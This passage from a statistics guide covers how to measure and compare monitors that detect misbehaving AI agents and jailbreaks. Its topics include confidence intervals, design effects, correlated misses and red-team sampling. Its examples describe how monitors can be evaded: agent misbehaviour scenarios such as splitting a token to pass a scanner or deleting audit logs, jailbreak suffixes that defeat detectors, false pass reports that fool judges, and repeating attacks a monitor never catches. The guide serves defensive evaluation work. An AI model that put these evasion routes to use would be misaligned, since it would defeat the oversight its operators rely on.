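Ten is a fairly low minimum, and whether it is enough depends on the figure being estimated. Ten misses can give a precise average if they are all similar, but not a precise share. If all ten of a company's misses were minor, it could claim only that more than 74% of its misses are minor.

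### When the threshold is uncertain too

All these intervals describe recall at a fixed threshold. Developers often report recall at a given FPR instead, such as "recall is 70% at an FPR of 0.1%". That claim is less certain, because the threshold's true FPR depends on which negatives happened to be in the calibration set.

If both samples are reasonably large, the two sources of error add up approximately as follows:

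variance of recall ≈ r(1 − r)/n + g² × f(1 − f)/m.

Here r is recall, n is the number of positives, f is the FPR, and m is the number of negatives used to set the threshold. g is the slope of the ROC curve at an FPR of f, which is how many points of recall the monitor gains for each additional point of FPR.

The earlier monitor, whose positive and negative scores are normal with the same standard deviation, has a recall of 22% at an FPR of 0.1%, where g is about 88. With 200 positives and a known threshold, measured recall has a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. Estimating the threshold from 30,000 negatives raises this to 3.3 points. Estimating the threshold from only 1,000 negatives raises the standard deviation to roughly 9 points, and collecting more positives would barely reduce it.

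A developer can include both sources without working out the slope by resampling positives and negatives together. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw n positives with replacement from the test positives.
2. Draw m negatives with replacement from the calibration set.
3. Set the threshold again from the drawn negatives.
4. Count the share of drawn positives above it.

The middle 95% of the recall values from a few thousand resampling rounds gives an interval for recall at the chosen FPR. This interval is unreliable when the threshold depends on the one or two highest-scoring negatives. A resample includes the highest-scoring negative about 63% of the time and never includes a higher-scoring one, so resampling can't show how high the negatives in another calibration set might score.

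Whether to include threshold uncertainty depends on the claim. The invented company will keep using its current threshold, so the binomial interval is right for its live monitor. It should resample both groups when it reports how good the monitor is at a given FPR or compares it with a monitor tested elsewhere. Biswas set each classifier's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 harmless prompts, so each threshold depends on about four of those prompts. The bootstrap resampled only the attacks, so its intervals apply to those particular thresholds. Intervals for the miss rate at a 1% FPR would be wider.

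### How many positives to collect

For an interval that extends h on either side of the estimated recall, the Wald formula gives the number of positives needed as n = z² × p(1 − p)/h², where p is the recall and z is set by the confidence level. The developer has to guess p first, and 50% is the most cautious guess because it requires the most positives.

| Expected recall | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±3 points |
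|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,068 |
| 70% | 81 | 323 | 897 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 385 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many positives. The company's 200 positives give a margin of about 6 points on either side, and it would need roughly 700 more to reduce that margin to 3 points.

A company that only needs to show that recall exceeds some minimum can use a lower bound instead. The next table gives the number of positives needed for a one-sided 95% lower bound at or above that minimum. With no misses, the numbers match those in the earlier table of minimum negatives because the arithmetic is the same.

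| Minimum recall | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

With the smallest test, the company risks failing a monitor that is good enough. A monitor with a true recall of 95% meets the 90% minimum but has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 positives. With 200 positives, the company could allow 12 misses, and the same monitor would pass about 80% of the time. The company has to choose the number of positives before the test. If it starts with 29 and adds more only after a miss, the monitor gets several chances to pass.

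Detecting a difference between two monitors takes more positives than testing one monitor against a fixed standard. Suppose one monitor has a recall of 80% and another 90%, and the company wants an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. If it tests them on separate sets, it needs about 200 positives for each monitor. With 40 each, its chance is only about one in four. Testing the monitor with 90% recall against a fixed standard of 80% takes about 108 positives.

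Using the same positives for both monitors can reduce the number needed, depending on how often the monitors disagree. If the better monitor catches everything the other catches, about 77 positives are enough. If their misses are unrelated, the company needs about 200, though each positive is used for both monitors. The company could estimate how often the monitors disagree from a small pilot test.

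### Comparing two monitors on the same positives

The invented company is considering a cheaper model for its second stage and wants to know whether it would lose recall. It sets the cheaper version's threshold for the same FPR and runs both versions on the 200 positives:

| | Cheaper version flags | Cheaper version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version flags | 122 | 18 | 140 |
| Current version misses | 6 | 54 | 60 |
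| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

Recall is 70% for the current version and 64% for the cheaper one. If the company treated these as results from two separate sets of positives, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −3 to 15 points, and the company couldn't tell which version was better. That calculation ignores that both versions were tested on the same easy and difficult cases.

McNemar's test uses only the 24 positives on which the versions disagree. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 is

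2 × (C(24, 0) + C(24, 1) + … + C(24, 6)) / 2^24 = 0.023.

The cheaper version therefore probably catches less. Two versions of one monitor might easily disagree on fewer than six of the original 40 positives, and the test then can't give a probability below 5%, even if every disagreement favours the same version.

McNemar's test doesn't estimate the size of the difference. If b and c are the counts of the two kinds of disagreement, here 18 and 6, the difference in recall is (b − c)/n. Its standard deviation is approximately √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, or 2.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of 1.3 to 10.7 points. The paired bootstrap resamples positives, keeping both versions' results for each one, and gives nearly the same interval. It can also reset both thresholds in every round using the same resampled negatives, which McNemar's test can't do.

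The company would have needed this interval even if the result had not been significant. With an interval from −1 to 8 points, for example, the cheaper version could still lose 8 points of recall. Before switching, the company should decide how much recall it is willing to lose and check that the whole interval is below that amount.

Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual paired interval and the paired bootstrap interval were too narrow for small samples. They recommend a Bayesian method that jointly estimates the two monitors' success rates and the correlation between them. It draws 10,000 combinations of these values, weights each by how well it fits the results, and estimates the difference in success rates from the weighted combinations. They also consider it reasonable to combine separate Beta posteriors for the two monitors, which is easier but usually gives a wider interval.

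Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, compared detectors at equal review budgets, which matches how a company with a fixed number of reviewers works. Three open language models answered questions from two mathematics benchmarks and then judged their own answers. One detector used the probability the model assigned to "yes, this is correct", and the other was a probe that read activations from the same judging step. Each detector flagged the 5% of answers it ranked most likely to be wrong, and recall was the share of wrong answers flagged. In each bootstrap round, Gulati and Wunder used the same resampled answers for both detectors and recalculated the 5% cutoffs.

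For the model Qwen2.5 on the benchmark GSM8K, the probe flagged 43 of 107 wrong answers and the self-judgment flagged 33. The separate Wilson intervals for recall, 31% to 50% and 23% to 40%, overlap considerably, but the paired interval for the difference excluded zero. The self-judgment had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.873 to 0.858. Across all six combinations of model and benchmark, the probe's recall was between 1.3 and 22.5 points higher at the 5% budget, and every paired interval excluded zero. At a 10% budget, the probe's recall was still higher in all six, but only four of the intervals excluded zero.

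Recall at a fixed review budget isn't comparable between data sets with different base rates. In one combination, 49% of the answers were wrong, so reviewing 5% of all answers could find at most about 10% of the errors. The probe's recall was 10.1%, almost the maximum. In another combination, where only 6% of the answers were wrong, its recall was 48.7%.

### Variation from training

A bootstrap over test cases keeps the monitor fixed, so its interval doesn't include variation from training. A probe's recall may change if the developer retrains it from a different random starting point. This matters when the developer wants to choose a probe design rather than one finished probe.

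*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* trained each probe design from 100 starting points, kept the version with the lowest validation error, and measured that version's test error. The three leading designs had weighted test errors of 2.50%, 2.53% and 2.64%. The study then resampled the training runs to estimate how often one design would beat another if the procedure were repeated. The 2.64% design would beat the 2.53% design in 51% of repetitions and the 2.50% design in 48%. All three clearly beat simple linear probes. The paper concluded that finding the best of the three would take more training runs or a larger test set.

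In the study's main comparison of probes and language models, the error bars for probes show how much the result depends on the training runs, while those for language models show how much it depends on the test cases. The probes' error bars therefore don't account for the chance that a new set of test cases would be harder. The study used a smoothed bootstrap for the probes because an ordinary bootstrap kept selecting the same best run. An ordinary bootstrap has a similar problem when a monitor catches every positive, because every resample then gives perfect recall.

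### Repeated tests and many comparisons

A 5% error rate applies to a single planned test. Suppose the company compares two equally good monitors after 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200 positives, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. Its chance of wrongly finding a difference is then about 14%. It can avoid this by testing only once, after all 200. To keep the option of stopping early, it can instead require significance at the 1% level in each of the five tests, which keeps the total risk at or below 5%.

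Comparing many monitors has the same effect. Ten monitors form 45 pairs, and if all ten are equally good, at least one pair will quite often look significantly different. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, so each of the 45 would need a p-value below about 0.1%. Gulati and Wunder made no such correction for their six combinations, and say so. The omission hardly affects their result at the 5% budget, because all six intervals excluded zero in the same direction. It leaves more doubt about the four at the 10% budget. They also chose one probe design in advance and used it throughout, so they could not pick whichever design did best in each test.

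The company would also overestimate recall if it reported only the highest result from ten monitors. If all ten have a true recall of 70% and their errors are unrelated, the highest result will average about 75% on 200 positives and about 81% on 40. The overestimate is smaller if all ten are tested on the same positives, because a difficult set lowers every monitor's result.

Breaking recall down by type of misbehaviour also creates many comparisons, and some types will score low by chance. With eight types and 25 positives of each, a monitor with a true recall of 70% on every type would typically have a measured recall of about 57% on its worst one. The company should collect more positives of that type before it retrains its monitor to fix the apparent weakness.

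### Test sets that every monitor passes

If three monitors each catch all 20 positives, each probably has a recall above 86% on such cases. But the company can't rank them, because McNemar's test relies on cases where the monitors disagree, and there are none. More positives of the same kind would raise the lower bound but wouldn't help much with the ranking, because the monitors would agree on nearly all of them.

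The company needs harder positives to tell the monitors apart. It could also compare them at a lower FPR, where each threshold is higher and the monitors miss some of the positives they caught before. This requires no new positives, but estimating the lower FPR requires more negatives, and the result is relevant only if the reviewers' capacity might shrink.

If the company removed the easy positives, the 122 that both the current and cheaper versions caught, 78 would remain. Recall would fall from 70% to 23% for the current version and from 64% to 8% for the cheaper one, even though neither version had become worse. McNemar's test would give the same result because the 24 disagreements would still be there. The company can therefore use the harder set to compare versions, but it needs the full set to estimate recall.

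## Correlated misses across scenarios

The intervals so far have treated the invented company's 200 positives as independent, but they come from only ten attack templates, each run 20 times. A template like this is a scenario: a task, environment or attack idea from which a developer generates several related test cases. The monitor's 140 catches vary widely between the ten:

| Scenario (invented) | Flagged, of 20 |
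|---|---|
| Copies a password file to an outside server | 20 |
| Deletes an audit log | 20 |
| Opens a remote login for itself | 18 |
| Raises its own permissions | 17 |
| Edits a test so that it always passes | 16 |
| Posts customer data on a public website | 15 |
| Installs a tampered software package | 12 |
| Hides a payment change in a large clean-up | 11 |
| Splits a secret token to get past a scanner | 7 |
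| Slightly weakens an encryption setting | 4 |

Twenty transcripts from one scenario share most of what decides whether the monitor catches the misbehaviour, so they are not independent tests. Every run of the encryption scenario has the same code, task and small change, while the agent's wording and the order of its steps vary. After seeing the monitor miss the first few runs, the company could predict most of the rest. The company learns a lot from the 20 runs about recall on that scenario, but much less about population recall, which also covers the templates that the red team could have written instead.

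### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

Intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike outcomes are within a scenario than between scenarios. It is 0 if recall is the same in every scenario, and 1 if the monitor flags either all or none of each scenario's transcripts. It equals the variance of recall between scenarios divided by p(1 − p), where p is overall recall. If p is 70% and ρ is 0.3, recall on individual scenarios has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

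To see what this does to the uncertainty, count each flagged positive as 1 and each missed one as 0. A single outcome has variance p(1 − p). Two outcomes from the same scenario have a covariance of ρ × p(1 − p), and two from different scenarios have none. The number of catches in a scenario with m transcripts is a sum of m outcomes. Its variance is the m single variances plus the covariances of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

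m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρ × p(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ].

If the outcomes were independent, the variance would be m × p(1 − p). Correlation multiplies this by the factor in square brackets, called the design effect. The same factor applies to the variance of recall over any number of scenarios of equal size. The number of positives divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, which is the number of independent positives that would provide as much information.

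For the company, m is 20. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 200 positives provide about as much information as 30 independent ones. Using 30 instead of 200 in the Wilson formula widens the interval for recall from about 63–76% to about 52–83%.

The company can estimate ρ from its own table. The ten scenario recalls have a variance of 0.073, but chance alone would produce a variance of only 0.7 × 0.3 / 20 = 0.0105. The ratio of about 7 estimates the design effect and implies that ρ is about 0.3. Ten scenarios are too few to estimate ρ precisely, and leaving out the encryption scenario would lower the estimate to about 0.2.

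A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for some language-model tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) introduced clustered standard errors, which account for groups of related questions, to model evaluation. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 with ten versions of each question. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, which has questions about passages of text, and only 1.10 on another reading test. None of these tests measured monitors, so a developer still needs to estimate the correlation from its own scenarios.

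Even a much smaller correlation can matter if the groups are large. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (2015), Cameron and Miller (a different Miller) describe a study of earnings across 49 American states in which the correlation within states was only 0.032. Each state had about 387 people, so the design effect was 13.3 and the correct standard errors were 3.7 times the usual ones.

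The design effect is larger when scenarios have unequal numbers of transcripts. The m − 1 in the formula then becomes the average size minus 1, plus the variance of the sizes divided by the average size. If half the company's scenarios had 5 transcripts and half had 35, the average would still be 20, but the design effect would be about 10 and the effective sample size about 20.

### More transcripts or more scenarios

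The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of scenarios divided by the correlation ρ, however many transcripts each scenario has. For ten scenarios and a correlation of 0.3, the limit is about 33, and the company's effective sample size is already 30.

| Scenarios | Transcripts in each | Total positives | Effective sample size | 95% interval at 70% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 23 | 49–85% |
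| 10 | 20 | 200 | 30 | 52–83% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 | 53–83% |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 | 57–81% |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 | 60–78% |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 63–76% |

Running each of the ten templates another 80 times would hardly change the interval. With 40 templates and five runs of each, the company would have the same 200 positives but three times as much information.

Writing a new scenario takes more work than running an existing one again, so a single run per scenario isn't always the best use of a red team's time. If a new scenario takes c times as much work as an extra run, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the most efficient number of runs per scenario is √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ). With c = 20 and ρ = 0.3, that is about 7. For roughly the work it put into ten scenarios with 20 runs each, the company could have had 15 scenarios with 7 runs each and an effective sample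 size of 37 or 38. The gain is modest because, at this ratio, adding scenarios takes so much work.

### Calculating the interval

The design effect gives a quick correction, but it requires a value for ρ. Three other methods work directly from the results.

To calculate a clustered standard error, the company adds up the outcomes within each scenario and measures how much the totals vary. For each scenario, it subtracts the 14 catches it would expect at 70% recall from the actual number. It squares these ten differences, adds them up to get 264, takes the square root and divides by the 200 positives. The result is 8.1 percentage points, compared with 3.2 if it treats the positives as independent. Miller's formula, which adds the product of every pair of deviations from the same cluster to the ordinary variance, gives the same result. He also recommends reporting the number of clusters next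 to the number of questions, so the company should write "200 positives from 10 scenarios".

The cluster bootstrap draws ten scenarios at random with replacement and takes all 20 transcripts from each. It then calculates recall, repeats both steps a few thousand times and reports the middle 95% of the recall values.

The beta-binomial model gives each scenario its own recall, drawn from a Beta distribution around the population recall. The spread of that distribution determines the correlation. Bowyer and colleagues fit the model with the same kind of weighted draws they use to compare two monitors. The beta-binomial is the simplest kind of hierarchical model, and more complex ones could add a level, for example to group templates that the same person wrote.

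| Method | 95% interval for the company's recall |
|---|---|
| Wilson, all 200 independent | 63–76% |
| Wilson, effective sample size of 30 | 52–83% |
| Clustered standard error × 1.96 | 54–86% |
| Clustered standard error, corrected for ten scenarios | 51–89% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 53–85% |
| Beta-binomial model | roughly 50–83% |

All the methods that account for scenarios give intervals at least 30 points wide. Using one of these methods matters much more than which one you choose.

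Two studies from 2026 resampled whole groups in this way. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models spot errors in 237 written solutions to 79 physics questions. Three models had each answered every question. The three solutions to a question share its wording, reference answer and difficulty, so the researchers resampled the questions 2,000 times, keeping each question's solutions together. Resampling single solutions would have made the intervals too narrow. The intervals don't include the effect of choosing different monitors, because the researchers resampled only the questions.

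Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, had 4,147 recorded agent steps from only 96 AgentDojo tasks. They resampled tasks 10,000 times, keeping all of a task's steps together, including those from runs under different kinds of attack. They also never tested a probe on a task from its training data. When they compared detectors by swapping two detectors' scores within whole tasks, 6 of 72 comparisons showed significant differences. With a task bootstrap, 22 did. They report both counts, but the two procedures also corrected for multiple comparisons in different ways, so the gap doesn't come from the resampling alone.

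Comparisons between monitors need the same treatment. McNemar's test assumed that the 24 disagreements between the company's current monitor and the cheaper version were independent. Suppose 12 of the 18 positives that only the current monitor flagged came from one scenario, and the remaining disagreements were scattered across the others. The standard error of the 6-point difference would then rise from 2.4 points to about 6, and the company could no longer tell which version was better.

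### Fewer than about twenty scenarios

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. In Cameron and Miller's simulations, tests that should reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time did so 6.8% of the time with 30 clusters, 8.1% with 20, 11.8% with 10 and 20.8% with 5. The rate was 18.3% with 10 clusters when half of them were five times the size of the others. Cameron and Miller don't give a fixed minimum, since "few" can mean fewer than 20 or fewer than 50 clusters depending on the data.

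A developer should at least multiply the clustered standard error by √(k/(k − 1)) for k scenarios and replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten scenarios that value is 2.262, which gives the 51–89% interval in the table. When all scenarios are the same size, this is the same as treating the ten recalls as ten observations and ignoring the 200 transcripts.

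The jackknife is better for unequal scenarios. It leaves out one scenario at a time and measures how much the estimate changes. In the simulations with ten clusters, it lowered the error rate from 11.8% to 9.2%. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) recommends jackknife standard errors in essentially all cases.

The ordinary cluster bootstrap doesn't solve the problem, because it can only reuse the observed scenarios. Five scenarios give only 126 different resamples. One unusual scenario can also split the resamples into two groups, those that include it and those that don't. If the monitor flags every transcript in every scenario, the interval again has zero width.

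Economists often use the wild cluster bootstrap instead. To test whether recall could be 85%, the company would calculate how far each scenario's number of catches is from 17, randomly reverse the sign of each difference and recalculate the test statistic. It would reject 85% if its actual result were more extreme than nearly all of the results with reversed signs. Repeating the test for other values gives an interval. With ten scenarios, the company can try all 1,024 combinations of signs. With five, the usual version has only 16 distinct results, too few to reach significance at the 5% level. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, combined the wild bootstrap with the jackknife and found the new versions more reliable when clusters are few or vary in size.

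In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only the Bayesian beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size, but it had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same model and prior. The prior gives only about a 10% chance that the correlation is below 0.3, so it tends to widen the interval when there are few scenarios and the prior has more influence. A company that has measured lower correlations on earlier tests could reasonably choose another prior, provided it does so before seeing the results.

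No method makes up for having very few scenarios. With three or four, listing the result for each one is better than claiming a population recall.

### Detection by attack family

A monitor's average catch rate can hide that it catches almost no cases of one kind. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce something it would normally refuse. The four main detectors read a model's internal activity. One of them, MTK, compares a prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. The researchers ran the detectors on four language models and twelve families of attack, and set the detection thresholds using prompts from real users.

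At a target FPR of 5%, MTK caught an average of 74% of prompts across the twelve families on Llama-3. It caught 96% of one family but 0.2% of another, SAA, which adds a string of adversarial text to a harmful request. Its AUROC on SAA was still 0.918. On Llama-2, the average across families was 57%, with results ranging from 3% to 96%. Because the families differ in size, pooling all the Llama-2 prompts would give about 51% instead.

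On a third model, Mistral, MTK's recall on SAA ranged from 0% to 100% across 50 runs with different reference banks, while its AUROC over all families stayed fairly stable. The runs also differed in other ways, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the same test prompts, changing only the bank, and recall still ranged from 0% to 100%. Across all their results, however, changing the bank did not consistently matter more than the choice of test prompts, so they don't claim that the bank is always the main source of variation.

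Such extreme swings are possible because the 500 SAA prompts in the test were nearly identical. They all had the same underlying request and received very similar scores. On Llama-2, lowering the threshold slightly raised recall on SAA from 11% to 100%, while the FPR rose only from 5.4% to 7.6%. With an intraclass correlation close to 1, the 500 prompts provide little more information than one. An ordinary interval based on 500 prompts would have been very narrow, but with another bank it would have covered completely different values.

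The researchers then built 850 SAA prompts with different requests. MTK still caught only 11% on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. When they removed the added string and kept the requests, it caught 94% and 97%, so the string mattered far more than the request. A developer who grouped these prompts by request would count 850 independent cases, even though they all share the feature that defeats the detector. Prompts should be grouped by whatever makes the monitor miss, but a developer may not know what that is before the test. Trying several groupings and reporting the widest interval is a reasonable precaution.

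Results by family also show when a change helps one kind of case and harms another. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 malicious prompts in the reference bank with SAA-like ones. On Llama-3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall on SAA as well, and average recall on the other families fell from 47% to 10%. Yeadon and colleagues found that giving monitors the correct answer raised recall by 30 points on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. On solutions with a reasoning error but a correct answer, recall changed by −8 points (interval −20 to +3). A single average would have made the monitors seem better at checking reasoning in general.

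The invented company should therefore publish its table of ten scenarios beside the 70%. With only 20 transcripts each, the figures for single scenarios are rough, and some will look low by chance. The encryption scenario's recall is too low to be explained by chance. If recall were really 70% everywhere, the probability that any of the ten scenarios would have 4 or fewer catches is about 1 in 18,000.

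### Repeated attempts

The chance that a monitor catches an agent that misbehaves repeatedly depends on whether the monitor's misses are correlated, as well as on its recall. If a monitor with 70% recall misses attempts independently, the chance that it misses all of three attempts is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. Another monitor could have the same recall because it always catches 70% of scenarios and never catches the others. If an agent repeats one scenario three times, the chance that this monitor misses all three attempts is 30%, and an agent that happens to use a scenario it never catches can repeat it indefinitely.

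The company's monitor is between these extremes. If an agent picks one of the ten scenarios at random and attempts it three times, the chance that the monitor misses all three attempts is the average of the cubed miss rates, or about 9.7%. The token and encryption scenarios account for four fifths of that.

| Attempts | All escape, independent attempts | All escape, same scenario repeated |
|---|---|---|
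| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.2% |

The last column assumes that attempts within a scenario are independent. If the agent also repeats details that worked before, more attempts will escape detection. The middle column applies if the agent switches to a new scenario at random each time. Safety arguments that rely on repeated chances to catch an agent therefore need both a recall figure and evidence of how much the agent's attempts vary.

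### Two monitors that miss the same cases

The same mistake is common with two monitors. If each has a recall of 70% and their misses are independent, both will miss 9% of positives. If they miss exactly the same cases, both will miss 30%, and the second monitor adds nothing. For miss rates q₁ and q₂,

joint miss rate = q₁ × q₂ + φ × √(q₁(1 − q₁) × q₂(1 − q₂)),

where φ is the correlation between the two monitors' misses. Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if φ is zero.

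Difficult scenarios alone are enough to make φ positive. Suppose a second monitor has the same recall as the first on each of the company's ten scenarios, and their misses within each scenario are unrelated. Both would miss 64% of the encryption transcripts but none of the password ones. Across all ten scenarios, both would miss 15.6% of transcripts rather than 9%.

Running both monitors on the same positives and counting the cases that both miss measures joint misses directly. The company already has these counts for the current and cheaper versions of its monitor. If their misses were independent, their miss rates of 30% and 36% would give a joint miss rate of 10.8%. Both versions actually missed 54 of 200 positives, or 27%, which is an unsurprising overlap for two versions of one monitor. Running both and reviewing whatever either one flags would raise recall only from 70% to 73%.

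The most useful number for choosing a second monitor is its recall on the positives that the first one misses. Here the cheaper version caught 6 of those 60, or 10%, although its overall recall was 64%. The company should calculate the interval for the 10% figure by resampling scenarios, since a handful of scenarios may account for most of the misses. It should also set both thresholds so that the two monitors together stay within the review budget, because otherwise the comparison ignores the false alarms that the second monitor adds.

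In Tehabsim and colleagues' results, all four internal detectors missed every SAA attack on both Llama-2 and Llama-3 at a target FPR of 1%. Given their average recall on Llama-3, all four would have missed only about 38% of attacks if their misses had been independent. A much simpler detector, which measures how improbable a stretch of text is, caught every SAA attack on both models. Its average recall over the twelve attack families on Llama-3 was only 16%, compared with 42% for the best internal detector, yet it would have been the more valuable addition. It did worse on attacks written in fluent language, and the study didn't test attacks adapted to avoid it.

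Monitors can also miss the same cases because they read the same misleading information. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven monitors solutions with wrong answers and told them the answers were certified as correct. The rate at which monitors flagged these solutions was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and it fell for all seven. If an agent's trajectory contains a false report that its work passed inspection, several language-model monitors could all accept it.

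Research on language models in general gives some reason to expect shared errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice problems and found 160 that every model got wrong. If errors were independent, we would expect only about three such problems, even if each model got 80% of all the problems wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined whether pairs of models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using three datasets with 349, 71 and 20 models. Models agreed substantially, especially if they were more accurate or had features in common. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no direct connection between them.

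These results don't give a joint miss rate for monitors. The second study measures how often models agree when both are wrong, but two monitors that miss the same positive always agree, because a miss is the only error they can make on it. A developer therefore needs to know how often two monitors miss together. The models studied are also old. Still, the link with accuracy suggests that replacing two weak monitors with two strong ones from different developers won't by itself make their misses independent. A developer could combine monitors that read different things, such as an activation probe and a language model that reads the agent's actions, but would still have to count their joint misses.

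## What red-team positives say about real misbehaviour

The invented company's recall of 70% depends on which kinds of misbehaviour its red team chose to produce. Suppose 100 of its 200 positives are overt, meaning that the agent misbehaves in one or two steps, and the other 100 are gradual, meaning that the misbehaviour is spread over many steps that each look ordinary. The same template can produce both kinds, because one agent may open a remote login with a single command while another sets it up piece by piece. The monitor flags 95 of the overt cases and 45 of the gradual ones.

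Recall over any mix of types is a weighted average,

recall = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … ,

where r₁ is the recall on the first type, w₁ is that type's share of all positives, and so on. In the test both shares are 50%, which gives 70%. If 80% of the positives in live traffic are gradual, recall there is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 45% = 55%, with the same monitor and the same threshold.

The company doesn't know the live shares, but it can calculate recall for every share it considers plausible:

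| Share of positives that are gradual | Recall |
|---|---|
| 30% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 100% | 45% |

If the company thinks the share lies between 30% and 90%, it should report a recall of 50% to 80%. Adding sampling error at both ends widens this to about 41% to 84%, even if all 200 positives are independent. With more than two types, the company finds the low end by giving each type its smallest plausible share, then assigning the rest up to each type's largest plausible share, starting with the type with the lowest recall.

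A company that doesn't know what share of live misbehaviour each type makes up can still report its recall on the worst type as a lower bound. Live recall is a weighted average of the recall on each type, so it is at least the recall on gradual cases, which is 45% (95% interval 36% to 55%). This holds only if the two types cover all live misbehaviour and recall on each is the same in live use as on the red-team cases.

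Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. With 100 positives of each type, the 70% estimate has a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, but the 55% estimate has one of 4.0 because it depends mostly on the gradual cases. If the company had expected 80% gradual cases from the start, the best split of its 200 positives would have been about 180 gradual and 20 overt, which would have lowered the standard deviation from 4.0 to 3.1 points.

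The cases the monitor catches in live traffic give biased estimates of each type's share, because the monitor catches some types more often than others. If 8 of the 10 daily positives are gradual and 2 are overt, the monitor flags on average 3.6 gradual cases and 1.9 overt ones, so gradual cases make up only 65% of its catches instead of 80%. Dividing each count by the monitor's recall on that type recovers the 8 and the 2, but this doesn't work for a type that the monitor never flags.

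### Spectrum bias in medicine

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. A diagnostic test's sensitivity (recall) depends on how ill the patients are. Suppose a blood test detects 90% of advanced cancers and 40% of early ones. Researchers try it on 100 hospital patients with diagnosed cancer, 80 of whom have advanced cancer, and measure a sensitivity of 80%. Doctors then use it to screen people without symptoms, among whom 80% of cancers are early, and sensitivity falls to 50%.

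The choice of negatives also matters. If the researchers compare their cancer patients with healthy volunteers, they will see few false alarms. In a clinic, many patients without cancer have other illnesses that may raise the same substance in the blood and cause more false alarms. Easy negatives in a monitor's test set similarly lower its measured FPR.

A related bias arises when the test result affects who gets a firm diagnosis. Suppose that 100 people in the screening programme have cancer and the blood test detects 50 of them. Doctors biopsy everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative, so they confirm 50 + 5 = 55 cancers. Among the confirmed cases, the test appears to have a sensitivity of 91%, when its true sensitivity is 50%.

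Medical researchers avoid both biases by recruiting everyone who arrives at the kind of clinic where doctors will use the test and giving them all the same thorough examination, whatever the test result. The equivalent for a monitor is to have people read a random sample of live traffic in full. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, they would read about 10,000 trajectories for each positive they found, so developers get most of their positives in other ways.

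### Where positives come from

The easiest positives to produce are scripted. A developer writes the bad trajectory, or has a language model write it from a template, so they know the label. But scripted trajectories share repeated patterns, and a trained monitor can learn those patterns instead of the misbehaviour. Abbasi and colleagues found that surface content, including remnants of the templates used to generate the data and fixed strings in the attacks, separated attacks from harmless traces within both of their benchmarks. Recall on such a test set is likely to be higher than recall on real misbehaviour.

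A developer can also prompt a real agent to misbehave. The agent then chooses its own steps, which makes the trajectory more varied. But its written reasoning may mention the instruction, which gives the monitor a clue that may be missing when an agent misbehaves unprompted. The agent may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", or reasoning about what an evaluator wants. Those models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, though one might expect them to behave better when they know they are being tested. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production. These results concern how often models misbehave, and it isn't clear how test awareness affects a monitor's recall. A remark such as "this is probably a test" might make one monitor more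 likely to flag the trajectory and another less likely.

Models that researchers have trained to misbehave do so without being told to. But all the positives from one such model share its training, so a thousand transcripts from three models are closer to three independent cases than to a thousand. Trained misbehaviour may be easier or harder to spot than spontaneous misbehaviour, probably depending on the training data, so it is hard to guess whether these positives make a monitor's catch rate look too high or too low.

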